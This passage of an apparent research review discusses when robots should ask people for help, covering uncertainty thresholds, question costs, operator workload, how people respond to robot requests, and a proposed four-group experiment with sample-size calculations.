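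The threshold comes from conformal prediction, which some failure detectors also use to limit false alarms. Ren and colleagues use it to keep the right option on the list in a chosen share of new tasks. In one experiment, a real arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's preferences, with a target of 75%. With KnowNo, the arm completed 74% of tasks, but it asked for help in 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of tasks. When it never asked, it completed 38% of tasks.

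The guarantee assumes that people answer correctly and that the robot can carry out the chosen step. In an office kitchen, a mobile robot using KnowNo had the right plan in 87% of tasks but completed only 76% of all tasks. KnowNo also doesn't account for how much a question inconveniences the person, so for a given target success rate, it asks just as often when the person is asleep as when they are standing at the counter.

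Later work has tried to reduce the number of questions or weigh their value against a penalty for asking. *CoFineLLM* (2025) trains the language model so that fewer options remain above the threshold. *Ask When It Pays* (2026), which covers robots searching for a particular object, sets the penalty for each type of question by how much uncertainty the answer usually removes. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), an assistant estimates the value of its best question, subtracts the penalty for asking, and asks only if the result exceeds the value of acting immediately.

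*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) addresses KnowNo's assumption that the robot can do whatever it chooses. The paper's system samples ten possible action sequences from the robot's policy, predicts the outcome of each and describes the outcomes in words. A vision-language model compares the descriptions with the instruction, and "none of the above" is always an option. If one outcome remains plausible, the robot acts. If several do, it asks what the person meant. If only "none of the above" remains, the policy probably can't do the task, and the robot asks the person to take over the controls.

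The researchers compared this with HG-DAgger, in which a person watches and takes over at will, and EnsembleDAgger, in which the robot requests a takeover when several copies of its policy disagree. The intervention rate here is the share of time steps in which the person was in control, with each question counted as one step.

| Task | New system | HG-DAgger | EnsembleDAgger |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
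| Cup into a bin, real arm | 6% | 10% | 16% |
| Block into a hole, real arm | 5% | 6% | 26% |
| Nut onto a peg, simulated | 5.8% | 20% | 27% |

EnsembleDAgger did worst, since disagreement doesn't always signal failure. On the block task, the new system's lead over HG-DAgger is too small to mean much. But HG-DAgger also requires the person to watch every run, and the intervention rate doesn't count that time. The rate also understates the time needed to answer questions, since an answer may take a person much longer than one time step.

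Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, adds the option of refusing. An instruction may be clear, ambiguous, impossible or unsafe, and each response has a cost in each case. For example:

| Response | Cost if the instruction is clear | Cost if it is unsafe |
|---|---:|---:|
| Carry it out | 0 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 0 |

If the robot estimates a 90% chance that an instruction is clear and a 10% chance that it is unsafe, the expected loss is 0.1 × 20 = 2.0 for carrying it out, 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1 for asking, and 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 for refusing, so the robot should ask. With the same loss values, it should carry out the instruction without asking only if the chance that it is clear exceeds 18/19, or about 95%.

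Derner fitted the probabilities on household instructions and tested the method with three small language models, each with and without a reasoning step. On new household instructions, Derner's method had an average cost of 0.28, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for three simpler methods. One of these put the table of costs in the prompt and asked the model for the cheapest response. Its poor result agrees with Pathak and Krishna's finding that a model can receive the costs and still not act on them. Derner's method also carried out none of the 142 unsafe test instructions, but it needs eleven outputs from the language model for each decision. Derner tested only decisions about written instructions, without a robot.

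### Learning when an alert is useful

These calculations need a figure for how much a person's help is worth. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) had a robot learn this figure from experience. The robot explores unfamiliar terrain and sometimes gets stuck or keeps going over the same ground. A remote operator can help by marking a point on the map for the robot to walk to.

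The researchers trained an alert policy on 134 recorded exploration runs in a simulator. The policy received a reward when the robot explored new ground, a larger reward when an alert led to help that got the robot exploring again, and a penalty when the help achieved nothing or the robot resumed exploring without help. The same network learned to predict how much progress the robot would make alone and with help. The policy tended to send alerts when it predicted little progress without help and, among those cases, more often when it predicted that help would work.

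Twenty people, mostly novices, then supervised a real Spot robot outdoors. Each did three ten-minute sessions in random order: one without alerts, one with alerts from a fixed rule, and one with alerts from the learned policy. The fixed rule sent an alert when the robot had moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds or had explored nothing new in 10 seconds. Throughout each session, participants also had to check photographs of objects the robot had detected.

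| Average per session | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned policy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Alerts | None | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts that led to help and new progress | None | 47% | 63% |
| Time from alert to recovery | None | 14.0 s | 11.0 s |
| Workload score (NASA-TLX, lower is better) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Trust score | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |

The robot explored 14% more ground with 37% fewer alerts under the learned policy than under the fixed rule. Most of the reduction in alerts seems to have come from those that were not useful. Multiplying the averages gives about eight useful alerts and nine others per session for the fixed rule, compared with about seven useful alerts and four others for the learned policy. The differences in area, number of alerts and workload were statistically significant, but those in trust and recovery time were not.

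Workload was highest when the robot never sent an alert. Without alerts, participants had to keep checking on the robot while they sorted photographs, and several said that alerts spared them this. So a robot can take up a person's attention even when it doesn't ask. The cost formula leaves this out because it counts attention only when the robot asks.

The fixed rule was a weak baseline. Jiang and colleagues also tried a simpler learning method in simulation. With simulated expert help, the robot explored 224 square metres using this method, compared with 232 using the new policy and 199 using the fixed rule. They did not test the simpler method with real people, but it might have brought much of the same benefit.

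### What a question costs a remote operator

Companies that run delivery robots have a strong interest in reducing how much attention each robot needs. Rojas (2026), in *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone*, cites a robot in Seoul as evidence of how much such machines still rely on people. The robot's operator, Woowa Brothers, announced the 99.2 percent figure on 2 December 2026, and it does not come from an independent study. Lim (2026), in *Baemin’s delivery robots go 7,000 km a month on their own*, also attributes the figure to the company.

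The fullest account is by Lee (2026), in *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help*. The 99.2% is a share of the distance travelled, not of journeys as the headline states. The robots travel about 7,000 kilometres a month, about 56 of them with human help. This distance is a poor measure of how often the robots need help or for how long, because a robot that waits five minutes at a kerb for an operator covers no distance.

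Lee also reports that remote interventions per delivery have fallen to about one eighth of their level in February 2025, when the service began. Over the same period, the monthly distance grew more than a hundredfold, from 56 kilometres, while the average trip became only slightly longer. The total number of interventions has therefore probably risen, perhaps more than tenfold.

One operator can now oversee more than 20 robots, up from two or three, partly because navigation has improved and partly because operators no longer watch every robot continuously. Instead, the system gives them a specific task when a robot needs help. *Attune* (2026), a study of remote operators' attention, describes both ways of working and notes that a badly designed interface can increase workload and draw attention to the wrong place. Rojas reports a similar trend at the American company Serve Robotics, which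 says new navigation software has cut its supervisors' interventions by a third.

When one person looks after many robots, their requests can overlap. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates the share of an operator's time that *N* robots would take up as

*ρ* = *N* × *T*_int / *T*_auto,

where *T*_int is the time a person spent helping one robot and *T*_auto is the length of its run. In a task with test tubes, a person helped for 42 seconds in a run of 1,365 seconds. Ten such robots would take up 10 × 42/1,365, or about 31% of an operator's time. For the three other tasks, the estimate ranges from 8.5% to 23.6%.

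An operator who is busy 31% of the time on average can still be needed by two robots at once. Each test tube robot needs help about 3.1% of the time. If the robots need help independently of one another, the chance that at least one of the other nine needs help when a robot calls is 1 − 0.969⁹, or about 25%. About one request in four would then have to wait, or the operator would have to handle two at once.

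The penalty for asking a question therefore depends on what else the operator is doing, but most calculations ignore this. *Value of Information* (2026), for example, assigns the same penalty to every question, and acknowledges that this is a simplification because nobody yet has a good model of mental load. In Pathak and Krishna's formula, if the penalty rose from 3 to 6 because the operator was busy, the threshold would fall from 0.59 to 0.24. A robot whose diagnosis is right 40% of the time should then ask when the operator is free and act on its diagnosis when the operator is busy.

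*Introducing ROADS* (2025) studied remote operators who guided automated vehicles past road works. Participants could handle several requests at once, within limits, and were more satisfied with two than with one. They were rested and alert, so the results may not hold at the end of a long shift.

Robots also interrupt people who don't appear in the operators' figures. *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026), a field study of delivery robots, found that workers followed the robots along their routes and that shop staff had to load them, respond to alerts and deal with orders that didn't fit. One worker said that if nobody opens the lid in time, "the app keeps beeping and we get a call". A robot can travel its whole route without remote help and still interrupt shop staff in this way.

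## How people respond when a robot asks for help

A request for help is useful only if the person understands it and then does the right thing. The calculations in the previous section assume that the probability of this is fixed, but in experiments it varies greatly with the robot's wording and the listener's knowledge. Requests might also teach people to predict the robot better, in which case its behaviour would surprise them less often even if the robot itself never changed.

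### Choosing words the listener will understand

In *Asking for Help Using Inverse Semantics*, Tellex and colleagues (2014) had small wheeled robots assemble an IKEA table from a 48-step plan. Before and after each step, the software used motion capture, which tracked every part, to check the step's conditions. If a condition was unmet, the software worked out what a person could do about it, such as handing over a table leg, and then had to put that action into words.

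Suppose the robot needs a white leg that is lying on a black table, while another white leg and a black leg are on the floor. "Hand me the leg" describes the action correctly, but the person could bring any of the three. The robot's language model (a much simpler kind than today's) estimates how well a sentence fits each possible action. Choosing the sentence that best fits the wanted action favours short sentences, because each extra phrase is one more thing that might fit imperfectly. Tellex and colleagues instead choose the sentence with the highest value of

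*P* = *f*(sentence, wanted action) / Σ *f*(sentence, action),

where *f* is the fit and the sum runs over all the actions the person might take. *P* is the probability that the listener picks the wanted action, if every action was equally likely before the robot spoke. The method is called inverse semantics because it takes a model built for understanding sentences and uses it to produce them. With made-up values for the fit, the example looks like this:

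| Sentence | Fit: wanted leg | Fit: other white leg | Fit: black leg | *P* |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| "Hand me the leg" | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 33% |
| "Hand me the white leg" | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 47% |
| "Hand me the white leg that is on the black table" | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 87% |

The longest sentence has the lowest fit with the wanted leg, but it wins because it fits the other two so badly.

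In an online test, people saw a picture of a scene with a request and chose which of five videos showed the right response. They chose correctly 21.0% of the time when the request was "Help me", about the rate expected from guessing. Fixed templates such as "Please hand me part 2" reached 47.0%, sentences chosen for fit alone 52.3%, and inverse semantics 64.3%. Requests that the researchers wrote by hand reached 94.0%, so inverse semantics still had a lot of room for improvement. Many people confused a leg "near" the table with one "under" it.

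Sixteen people then worked on their own assembly task while the robots built the table beside them. For eight of them, the robots said only "Please help me", and for the other eight, they used inverse semantics to make specific requests. People intervened without an error 57.1% of the time after the vague request and 77.6% of the time after a specific one. They succeeded within a minute 70.3% and 80% of the time, a smaller difference that could be due to chance. People who heard the vague request could try one thing after another until something worked, so the vagueness mostly led to extra attempts.

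The robots also had problems that no participant could solve. In four hours of trials, the experimenters stepped in 34 times to protect the hardware or break an endless loop, and restarted crashed software five times.

### Listeners who know less than the robot

Inverse semantics uses one model of the listener for everybody. *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (2026), by Ekpo, Vijay and colleagues including Tellex, tests what happens when listeners differ. In its browser game, one person writes a request on a robot's behalf, and both informed and uninformed listeners try to carry it out. Only the informed listeners can see reference information, such as the names of parts. One task is to connect two robot parts with invented names such as "Vornak".

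Uninformed listeners succeeded in 47.9% of attempts, compared with 76.2% for informed listeners, even though the writers knew what their listeners might be missing. In the task with invented names, uninformed listeners did better when the request also described a part's colour or shape. A robot that says "Please reconnect the lidar" should therefore probably add that the lidar is the black cylinder on top.

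The researchers also tested 24 requests written by language models. Informed listeners succeeded 73.9% of the time and uninformed listeners 57.5%. The smaller gap is encouraging, but the researchers collected these results separately from those for human-written requests, so the comparison doesn't establish that models write better requests than people. Unlike listeners in the game, a person in a kitchen could ask what a word meant. But the robot would then have to understand the conversation, and the models that Pathak and Krishna tested often misread answers in everyday language.

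### Whether people keep helping

In *Help, Anyone?*, Bajones, Weiss and Vincze (2016) studied repeated requests for help. Nineteen pairs of people built models while a robot carried Lego bricks between them. They believed the robot was autonomous, but a hidden operator was driving it. The operator staged failures only in the middle of three phases, on every second trip. The robot got lost, couldn't reach its goal or got stuck against an obstacle, and each time it explained the problem and asked for a push.

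The robot received help all 112 times it asked, although one pair started helping only after an experimenter told them to follow the robot's instructions. The person who had given the robot its last command helped in 90% of cases, which suggests that a robot should ask that person first.

Ratings of the robot's intelligence fell from about 3.7 out of 5 in the first phase to about 3.4 in the middle one, then rose to 3.8. These changes were not statistically significant, but a study of this size could easily miss a modest effect. The ratings recovered after the failures had stopped, so the robot's success may explain the recovery better than its requests do. Participants were willing to help, but the frequent requests soon annoyed them, especially when the robot needed help on its last trip.

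When the robot had failures that nobody had staged, people tried the remedies it had asked for during earlier failures. After some staged failures, they started towards the robot before it had asked for help. They had evidently learned what to do with a stuck robot, which is useful but different from being able to predict when it will get stuck or what it will do next. This learning can't all be attributed to the robot's requests, because the experimenter had pushed the robot across the room in front of the participants before the session began. Bajones and colleagues don't report how often the reused remedies worked. Some attempts to help made things worse, as when people accidentally pressed the robot's bumper and locked its brakes.

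People are much less helpful when the robot's problem is not also theirs. In *Modeling Human Helpfulness with Individual and Contextual Factors for Robot Planning* (Nanavati, Mavrogiannis and colleagues, 2021), 140 people worked in a virtual office, where they maintained computers and lost points if they were late. A mail robot sometimes asked them to lead it to a room. They led it there 29.3% of the time, clicked "Can't Help" 21.3% of the time and ignored it 45.3% of the time.

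The researchers fitted a model to these responses. The probability that a person helps is

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*x*)), with *x* = *h* − 0.05 − 5.90*b* − 8.60*bρ*.

Here *b* is how busy the person is, measured as the time their own task needs divided by the time they have. The share of the last five encounters in which the robot asked for help is *ρ*, and *h* is the person's own helpfulness, which averages zero. For a person of average helpfulness, the model gives these probabilities:

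| How busy the person is | Robot asked in 1 of the last 5 encounters | Robot asked in all 5 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Free time (*b* = 0) | 49% | 49% |
| Just enough time to help (*b* = 1/7) | 24% | 11% |
| Barely enough time for their own task (*b* = 1/3) | 7% | 1% |

Frequent requests make busy people less likely to help but don't affect people with time to spare. Differences between individuals have an even larger effect. When people have free time, someone one standard deviation more helpful than average helps 92% of the time, compared with 8% for someone one standard deviation less helpful than average.

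In a second experiment with 100 people, a robot used this model to decide when to ask, while learning how helpful each person was. Over 20 encounters, it asked 7.8 times on average and received help 3.8 times. A version that ignored differences between people asked 9.6 times and received help 3.3 times, and a version that ignored busyness asked 10.4 times and received help 3.5 times. A robot that seeks out helpful people will also keep interrupting the same people, and Nanavati and colleagues warn that this burden could fall mostly on women.

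Some participants helped because they thought their help might improve the robot, or were willing to help only if it did. The robot never improved, because the study required one that depended on people throughout. People might therefore help for longer if a robot visibly learned from their corrections, but this experiment could not test that.

Failures can also make people less willing to help a robot. In *Interaction Needs and Opportunities for Failing Robots* (Morales, Carter and colleagues, 2019), 64 people watched a large two-armed robot pack groceries and, at one point, repeatedly fail to pick up a cereal box. Of the 32 people who had seen no earlier failures, 26 helped. The other 32 had already seen the robot throw a foam potato past them or swing its arm wildly, and then crush a bag of crisps or push the shopping off the table. Only 19 of them helped. The difference was barely statistically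 significant, and the robot never asked for help aloud. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) found a similar pattern with milder failures. In that study, 90% of participants were willing to let a robot try again after one failure, but only 63% after two.

### Explaining a failure before or after it happens

A robot can sometimes detect a likely failure and explain it before trying the step. In *Reactive or Proactive?*, LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues (2024) compared such early explanations with later ones. They showed 186 people videos of a robot trying to put a screw into a tray of gearbox parts while an experimenter sabotaged the task. In one version, the robot said only that it could not complete its task, after it had failed. In another, it said which action had failed and why: "I could not pick screw because I was not able to detect screw".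 In the third, software monitored the assumptions behind each step, and the robot reported a violated assumption before attempting the step that depended on it.

Viewers then chose the cause of the failure from a list:

| What had gone wrong | Bare notice afterwards | Explanation afterwards | Explanation beforehand |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The screw bin was empty | 24% | 38% | 63% |
| Someone moved the bin during the search | 59% | 57% | 73% |
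| The tray was out of reach | 33% | 39% | 81% |

An accurate explanation can still mislead. When the bin was empty, the later explanation led 52% of viewers to conclude that the bin held screws the robot couldn't see. Someone who believed that might adjust the lighting instead of refilling the bin.

Trust averaged 3.66 out of 7 with the bare notice, 4.08 with the later explanation and 4.47 with the early one. The early explanations gave the reason for the failure, while the later ones gave only the action that failed. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of timing from the effect of content, and a late explanation that gave the true reason might have done as well.

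In Pathak and Krishna's calculation, a person names the right cause of a failure 80% of the time. Viewers who heard only the bare notice did much worse in all three scenarios. They had only a video to judge from, but the comparison suggests that a robot should tell the person what it knows before relying on their diagnosis.

### What people expect after a failure

Violette and colleagues used bets to measure how reliable people expected a robot to be. Their 326 participants watched videos of a robot arm that was supposed to put a plastic bottle in the bin. Before each video, they bet two dollars on either the robot or a coin toss, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers turned this rating into a "perceived reliability" score from −5 to +5 by making it negative for bets on the coin. The table shows how the average score changed after the first video.

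| What the robot did | Video ended there | Robot then succeeded |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pushed the bottle instead of grasping it (slip) | −3.40 | +0.23 |
| Froze for 15 seconds (lapse) | −2.46 | +1.60 |
| Put a marker in a mug (mistake) | −1.68 | +1.13 |
| Put a stapler in the bin (mistake) | −0.67 | +0.61 |
| Put a reusable flask in the bin (mistake) | +0.19 | +1.93 |
| Succeeded at once | n/a | +1.31 |

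The evidence that the kinds of failure differ is weak once the researchers correct for multiple tests, but there is strong evidence that success repairs the damage. When the robot succeeded within the same video, the earlier failure made no detectable difference. After two more successful videos, 95% of all participants bet on the robot with a confidence of at least 3, although those whose first video had ended in failure remained slightly less confident.

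The bets show that people update their expectations quickly, but not that their predictions improve. Every later video showed a success, so a participant who bet against the robot after watching it slip made a worse prediction than before. The mistakes are more worrying because people can miss them. In the flask condition, 42% of viewers said the robot had succeeded, and confidence did not fall. A person who doesn't notice that a robot has picked up the wrong object has no reason to expect it to happen again. Robots often miss these failures too, because the grasp and the placement both work.

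Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or 'Noise'*, observed people who came back to a robot arm that made coffee in a university corridor for three weeks. Its software made it fail at random, for example by leaving out the coffee capsule, and it also failed in unplanned ways. The 49 participants saw 43 errors and visibly reacted to all but one. They physically helped after 44% of the errors, without being asked. But the robot couldn't recognise their help, and some of it was wrong, which caused further errors that people blamed on the robot.

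Seven people used the robot more than once. Three of them had seen it fail on an earlier visit and reacted when it did not fail again, one by saying "oh it worked this time". They had expected it to go wrong at a specific point, so its correct action was unexpected. This shows that people's expectations of a robot can be wrong, but three people are too few to estimate how often they are.

Repeated failures may be easier to predict when they are all the same kind. Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026), in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, had 54 people solve six tangram puzzles with a robot that failed during three of them. For 18 people it failed the same way each time, and for the other 36 it froze once, misplaced a piece once and missed a grasp once. After the second failure, people rated the robot as less intelligent if it had failed in a new way than if it had repeated the first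 failure. This difference had disappeared by the third failure, and trust never differed significantly. The researchers suggest that a familiar failure is more predictable, but they did not ask anyone to predict what the robot would do.

### Robots that ask compared with robots that don't

To measure the effect of asking for help, an experiment needs a group, or at least a session, in which the robot fails without asking. Most of the studies above have neither. Tellex and colleagues compared two wordings of a request, and Ekpo and colleagues compared listeners and writers. The Lego robot asked for help after every staged failure, and even the mail robot that asked least often in the first office experiment did so in one encounter out of five. The robots in the grocery, screw, betting and coffee studies never asked for help.

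The tangram experiment compared three responses to failure, and each participant experienced all three. In one, the robot carried on in silence. In another, it said that something might have gone wrong, apologised and asked the person to make any fixes needed. In the third, it explained what had happened, apologised and, if a piece was missing or misplaced, corrected the problem itself.

After a missed grasp or a misplaced piece, people trusted the robot more if it had asked for help than if it had stayed silent. Trust did not differ significantly between asking for help and self-correction. After a freeze, which needed no repair, the robot's response made no reliable difference. Participants described the silence as confusing, and several didn't know whether they were supposed to step in. Participants were divided about the request. One felt more sympathetic towards the robot and was glad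 to help, while another took the request as proof that it couldn't manage alone.

The robot's request for help came with an admission of failure and an apology. Whenever the robot admitted a missed grasp or a misplaced piece and apologised, it also asked for help or corrected the problem itself. People may have valued learning that the robot had noticed its failure, whether or not it asked for anything. They also rated how reliable and competent the robot seemed. Its failures were scripted, so no answer to its request could have changed what it did in the next puzzle.

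*On-Demand Human Assistance for Task Continuation under Physical Action Failures* (2026) compared a litter-collecting robot that asked for help when it recognised a failure with one that worked alone and one that a person controlled remotely. The robot that worked alone often got stuck in a loop, either searching for an object it couldn't find or dropping the object it was carrying and going back to searching without noticing. The robot that asked for help got further with its task, and at the easiest level it did nearly as well as the remote-controlled one. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of asking from the effect of the help, so a person who was watching and stepped in unasked might have achieved as much.

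The exploration study by Jiang, Paris and colleagues also included sessions in which the robot sent no alerts. Compared with those sessions, alerts reduced the operators' workload but had no clear effect on their trust.

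## What it would take to show that asking reduces later unexpected behaviour

A robot that asks for help can finish its current task and still behave just as unexpectedly the next day. To show that asking changes later behaviour, researchers have to follow each correction from the failure that prompted it to the robot's later attempts. The correction can be lost at several points in between.

### From a failure to a lasting correction

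For asking to reduce later unexpected behaviour, the robot must notice the failure, ask when an answer would help, get a correct answer, use it, keep it, and apply it later without causing new faults. The table uses made-up percentages to show how many of 100 failures would get through each of the first five steps.

| Premise | Share that passes | Failures left |
|---|---:|---:|
| The robot notices the failure | 90% | 90 |
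| It asks when an answer would help | 80% | 72 |
| It gets a right answer | 80% | 58 |
| It uses the answer | 90% | 52 |
| It keeps the answer | 70% | 36 |

No step fails more than 30% of the time, yet only 36 of the 100 failures leave a lasting correction.

The sixth premise determines how much those 36 corrections help. Suppose the kitchen robot departs from its instructions in 20 of every 100 attempts, each departure is a failure that would recur, and a lasting correction prevents every repeat. Departures then fall by 36%, to about 13 per 100 attempts. If the corrections also cause 3 new departures per 100 attempts, the total rises to about 16, cancelling more than 40% of the reduction.

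*Skill-Space Shooting for Autonomous Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) reports measured rates for some of these steps, with models doing the work that a person would otherwise do. One model decides when the robot needs correcting, with 71–83% accuracy. A second picks the stage or skill to correct, with 90–100% accuracy, and the chosen skill repairs 70–77% of the failures that the first model correctly flagged. The paper calculates that three tries would repair 97.3–98.8% of these failures, assuming the tries are independent. But a skill that fails because a bowl is too heavy will probably fail all three times.

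People's corrections are less reliable than the table's 80%, at least when they take over the controls. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot on three tasks while it was learning. The person's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8–69.9% of corrections. With those figures, the third row would show 23 to 32 lasting corrections instead of 36. These estimates may be too low, because a takeover can rescue a task even if many of its individual movements are poor.

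A right answer can also become wrong when the robot reuses it. *In-Context Learning for Robots* (2026), a survey, gives the example of an adjustment that freed a jammed connector when the robot measured high resistance. The robot should not repeat that adjustment if misalignment caused the next jam. The survey recommends storing each correction with what the robot observed and what happened afterwards, so that the robot can check whether the same conditions hold.

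### Two meanings of less unexpected behaviour

The claim could mean that the robot strays less from its instructions or that it surprises people less. It can do one without the other. For example, if a robot takes the mug every time someone asks for the bowl, people soon stop being surprised, even though the robot still isn't doing what they asked.

For the first meaning, a suitable measure is the number of departures per attempt, as judged by raters who watch recordings without knowing which kind of robot they are seeing. The criteria need care because raters can disagree about the same attempt. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) describes how three of its authors watched a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate, and tip the cup over while putting it down. Two called the attempt a failure and the third called it a success. The paper recommends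 that the person who designs the behaviour write detailed criteria beforehand and that someone else do the rating. Its list of questions for raters includes whether the robot had any unexpected collisions.

Raters should count departures separately from failures, since a robot can knock over a glass and still deliver the bowl. A change in training can also affect departures unintentionally. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), researchers at the Toyota Research Institute removed motionless moments from the start of the training demonstrations, and one of their simulated policies then began an unrequested task more often.

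For the second meaning, researchers can pause the robot, ask the person what the robot will do next, and then let it continue. *Demonstration Based Explainable AI for Learning from Demonstration Methods* (2024) did something similar with 26 people, counting correct predictions of a robot's next action and of its goal. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), an experiment with an AI classifier, shows how to keep such a test fair. The researchers decided in advance that their main measure would be the share of 20 test cases in which people correctly predicted the classifier's decision, and they hid the decisions until the test was over.

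Asking people how surprised they feel is easier but gives weaker evidence. Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, showed online participants facts about a robot, such as its success rate on a similar task, followed by a video of an attempt. The more kinds of facts people received, the more they felt they had enough information to predict the outcome, but people who feel informed may still predict incorrectly.

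People's prediction scores can rise even if they have learned nothing about the robot. A person who always guesses that the robot will follow instructions scores 80% if it departs from them in 20% of attempts, and 90% if it departs in 10%. To find out whether people learn anything from the robot's requests, researchers could also test everyone on the same set of recordings from one robot.

### Four groups of robots

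An experiment could assign people at random to one of four groups. In a training phase, each person works with a robot that follows one of these rules:

| Group | What happens during training | What the robot keeps |
|---|---|---|
| No request | After a failure, the robot reports it and continues alone | Nothing |
| Ask and forget | After a failure, the robot asks and uses the answer once | Nothing |
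| Ask and keep | After a failure, the robot asks and uses the answer | The correction |
| Scheduled correction | A person corrects the robot at times set by a schedule | The correction |

In the test phase that follows, every robot attempts the same new tasks. None may ask for help, so raters can't tell the groups apart by listening for requests. People step in only to prevent harm.

In the group where the robot doesn't ask for help, it should still report its failures in the same words as in the other groups. In the tangram experiment described earlier, requests for help always came with an admission of failure, so people might have been responding to the admission rather than to the request.

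Comparing "ask and keep" with "no request" gives the total effect of asking, being corrected and remembering, while comparing it with "ask and forget" isolates the effect of remembering. *CRAFT* (2026) made a comparison similar to the second, using a simulated robot that stored its own repairs. After conditions became slippery, the robot made two practice attempts. It then completed 16 of 16 slippery tasks if its memory could still change, and 0 of 16 if the researchers had frozen the same memory beforehand. No person gave any corrections, so the result supports only the premise about keeping an answer.

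In the test phase, robots in the "ask and forget" and "no request" groups have the same policy and have stored nothing, so they should depart from their instructions equally often. A clear difference would suggest a flaw in the experiment. Only the people in the "ask and forget" group have heard requests. If they predict the robot's behaviour better, they learned something about it from the requests or from answering them.

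The comparison between "ask and keep" and "scheduled correction" is the most important one for testing the effect of asking itself, because both robots receive corrections and keep them, but only the "ask and keep" robot chooses when to receive them. Researchers would pair each scheduled robot with one that asks and give it the same number of corrections, of the same kind and about the same length. Jiang and colleagues matched the number of episodes in their tests of the PHIL preview system, but an episode could contain several takeovers, so matching episodes is not enough.

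If "ask and keep" does best, the robot chose better moments than those set by an arbitrary schedule. A person watching the robot might choose even better ones. Testing that would take a fifth group, in which people watch constantly and correct the robot whenever they like.

### Other reasons for a fall

Many studies of learning from corrections count how often people intervene. This number can fall because people have grown tolerant of the robot's mistakes. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, had 60 people supervise a robot arm through 64 placements each. For half of them, the arm was set to get 75% of placements wrong, and for the other half 25%. People failed to correct 11.3% of the less accurate robot's mistakes, compared with 2.8% of the more accurate robot's. They also interrupted 9.8% of the placements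 that the more accurate robot was about to get right, compared with 2.0% for the less accurate one.

These two habits distort the count. In 100 placements, the poor robot would make 75 mistakes and receive about 67 corrections, while the good robot would make 25 mistakes and receive about 32. Mistakes differ by a factor of three but corrections by only about two, so here the count understates the improvement. If people instead became more tolerant of a robot that never changed, the count would fall even though the robot had not improved. People did not become more tolerant within Wang and colleagues' sessions, where they missed fewer mistakes in the second half than in the first, but a session is much shorter than months with a household robot.

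Requests may also fall because the robot asks less readily. Suppose it departs from its instructions in 20 of 100 attempts and asks for help in 15 of them. If engineers raise the threshold for asking, requests may fall to 8 while departures stay at 20. Reducing supervision is useful in itself. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) reports a 40% improvement in takeover cost and learning efficiency over an earlier method in which the agent also decides when to request help. But takeover cost doesn't measure the number of departures, so raters should score every attempt in the test phase, whether or not anyone intervened.

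Comparing a failed attempt with the next one also creates a false appearance of improvement. A robot that behaves unexpectedly at random in 20% of attempts will behave as expected 80% of the time on the next attempt, even if it learns nothing. *LEAF* (2026) measured this effect by giving agents that control robots further attempts at 57 failed cases. Agents with a full record of their earlier attempts solved 36 cases, but agents with no memory of those attempts still solved 14. Without the memory-free agents for comparison, researchers would have credited all 36 solutions to the record.

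Help can also make the next attempt easier without teaching the robot anything, as when a person puts a fallen bowl back in the middle of the table. *Practice Is Not Free* (2026) therefore estimates the chance of success straight after a failure separately from the chance after a fresh start. Its robot asks for a reset only if the difference is worth the person's time. A reset took 8.8 seconds, and the researchers valued a success at 50 seconds of robot time. If a second of the person's time counts the same as a second of the robot's, a reset has to raise the chance of success by at least 8.8/50, or about 18 percentage points. Starting every test attempt in the four-group experiment from a fresh arrangement removes this advantage.

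Corrections also add training data, and more data of any kind may help. In *Scaling Bimanual Household Manipulation from 1,500 hours of Demonstrations to On-Policy Corrections* (2026), a robot's success at folding clothes rose from 34% with 30 hours of ordinary demonstrations to 84% with 120 hours. If a study only compared a robot before and after adding 90 hours of corrections, it would not show whether 90 more hours of ordinary demonstrations would have helped as much.

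*DreamVLA* (2026) controlled for this by comparing 800 training runs that included corrections with 800 ordinary successful runs, using a simulated humanoid robot. The policy trained with corrections succeeded at the four tasks 54%, 60%, 69% and 18% of the time, and the policy trained without them succeeded 0%, 54%, 57% and 0% of the time. *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026) also found corrections more useful than the same number of extra demonstrations. Neither result shows that the robot has to ask for the corrections, so the scheduled group is still needed.

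The laboratory can also change during a study. Kress-Gazit and colleagues had a shirt-folding policy that succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts. After someone reorganised the lab, it failed all 8 attempts from the same starting arrangements. If researchers tested robots that don't ask for help in spring and robots that do in summer, a change like this could produce the entire difference between the groups. They should alternate between the groups within each session.

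### How many attempts the experiment needs

Suppose the robot departs from its instructions in 20% of test attempts without requests and in 10% with "ask and keep". For a standard test with a 5% false-positive rate and 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size), the number of attempts in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

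where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates. This gives 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.09)/0.01 = 196.

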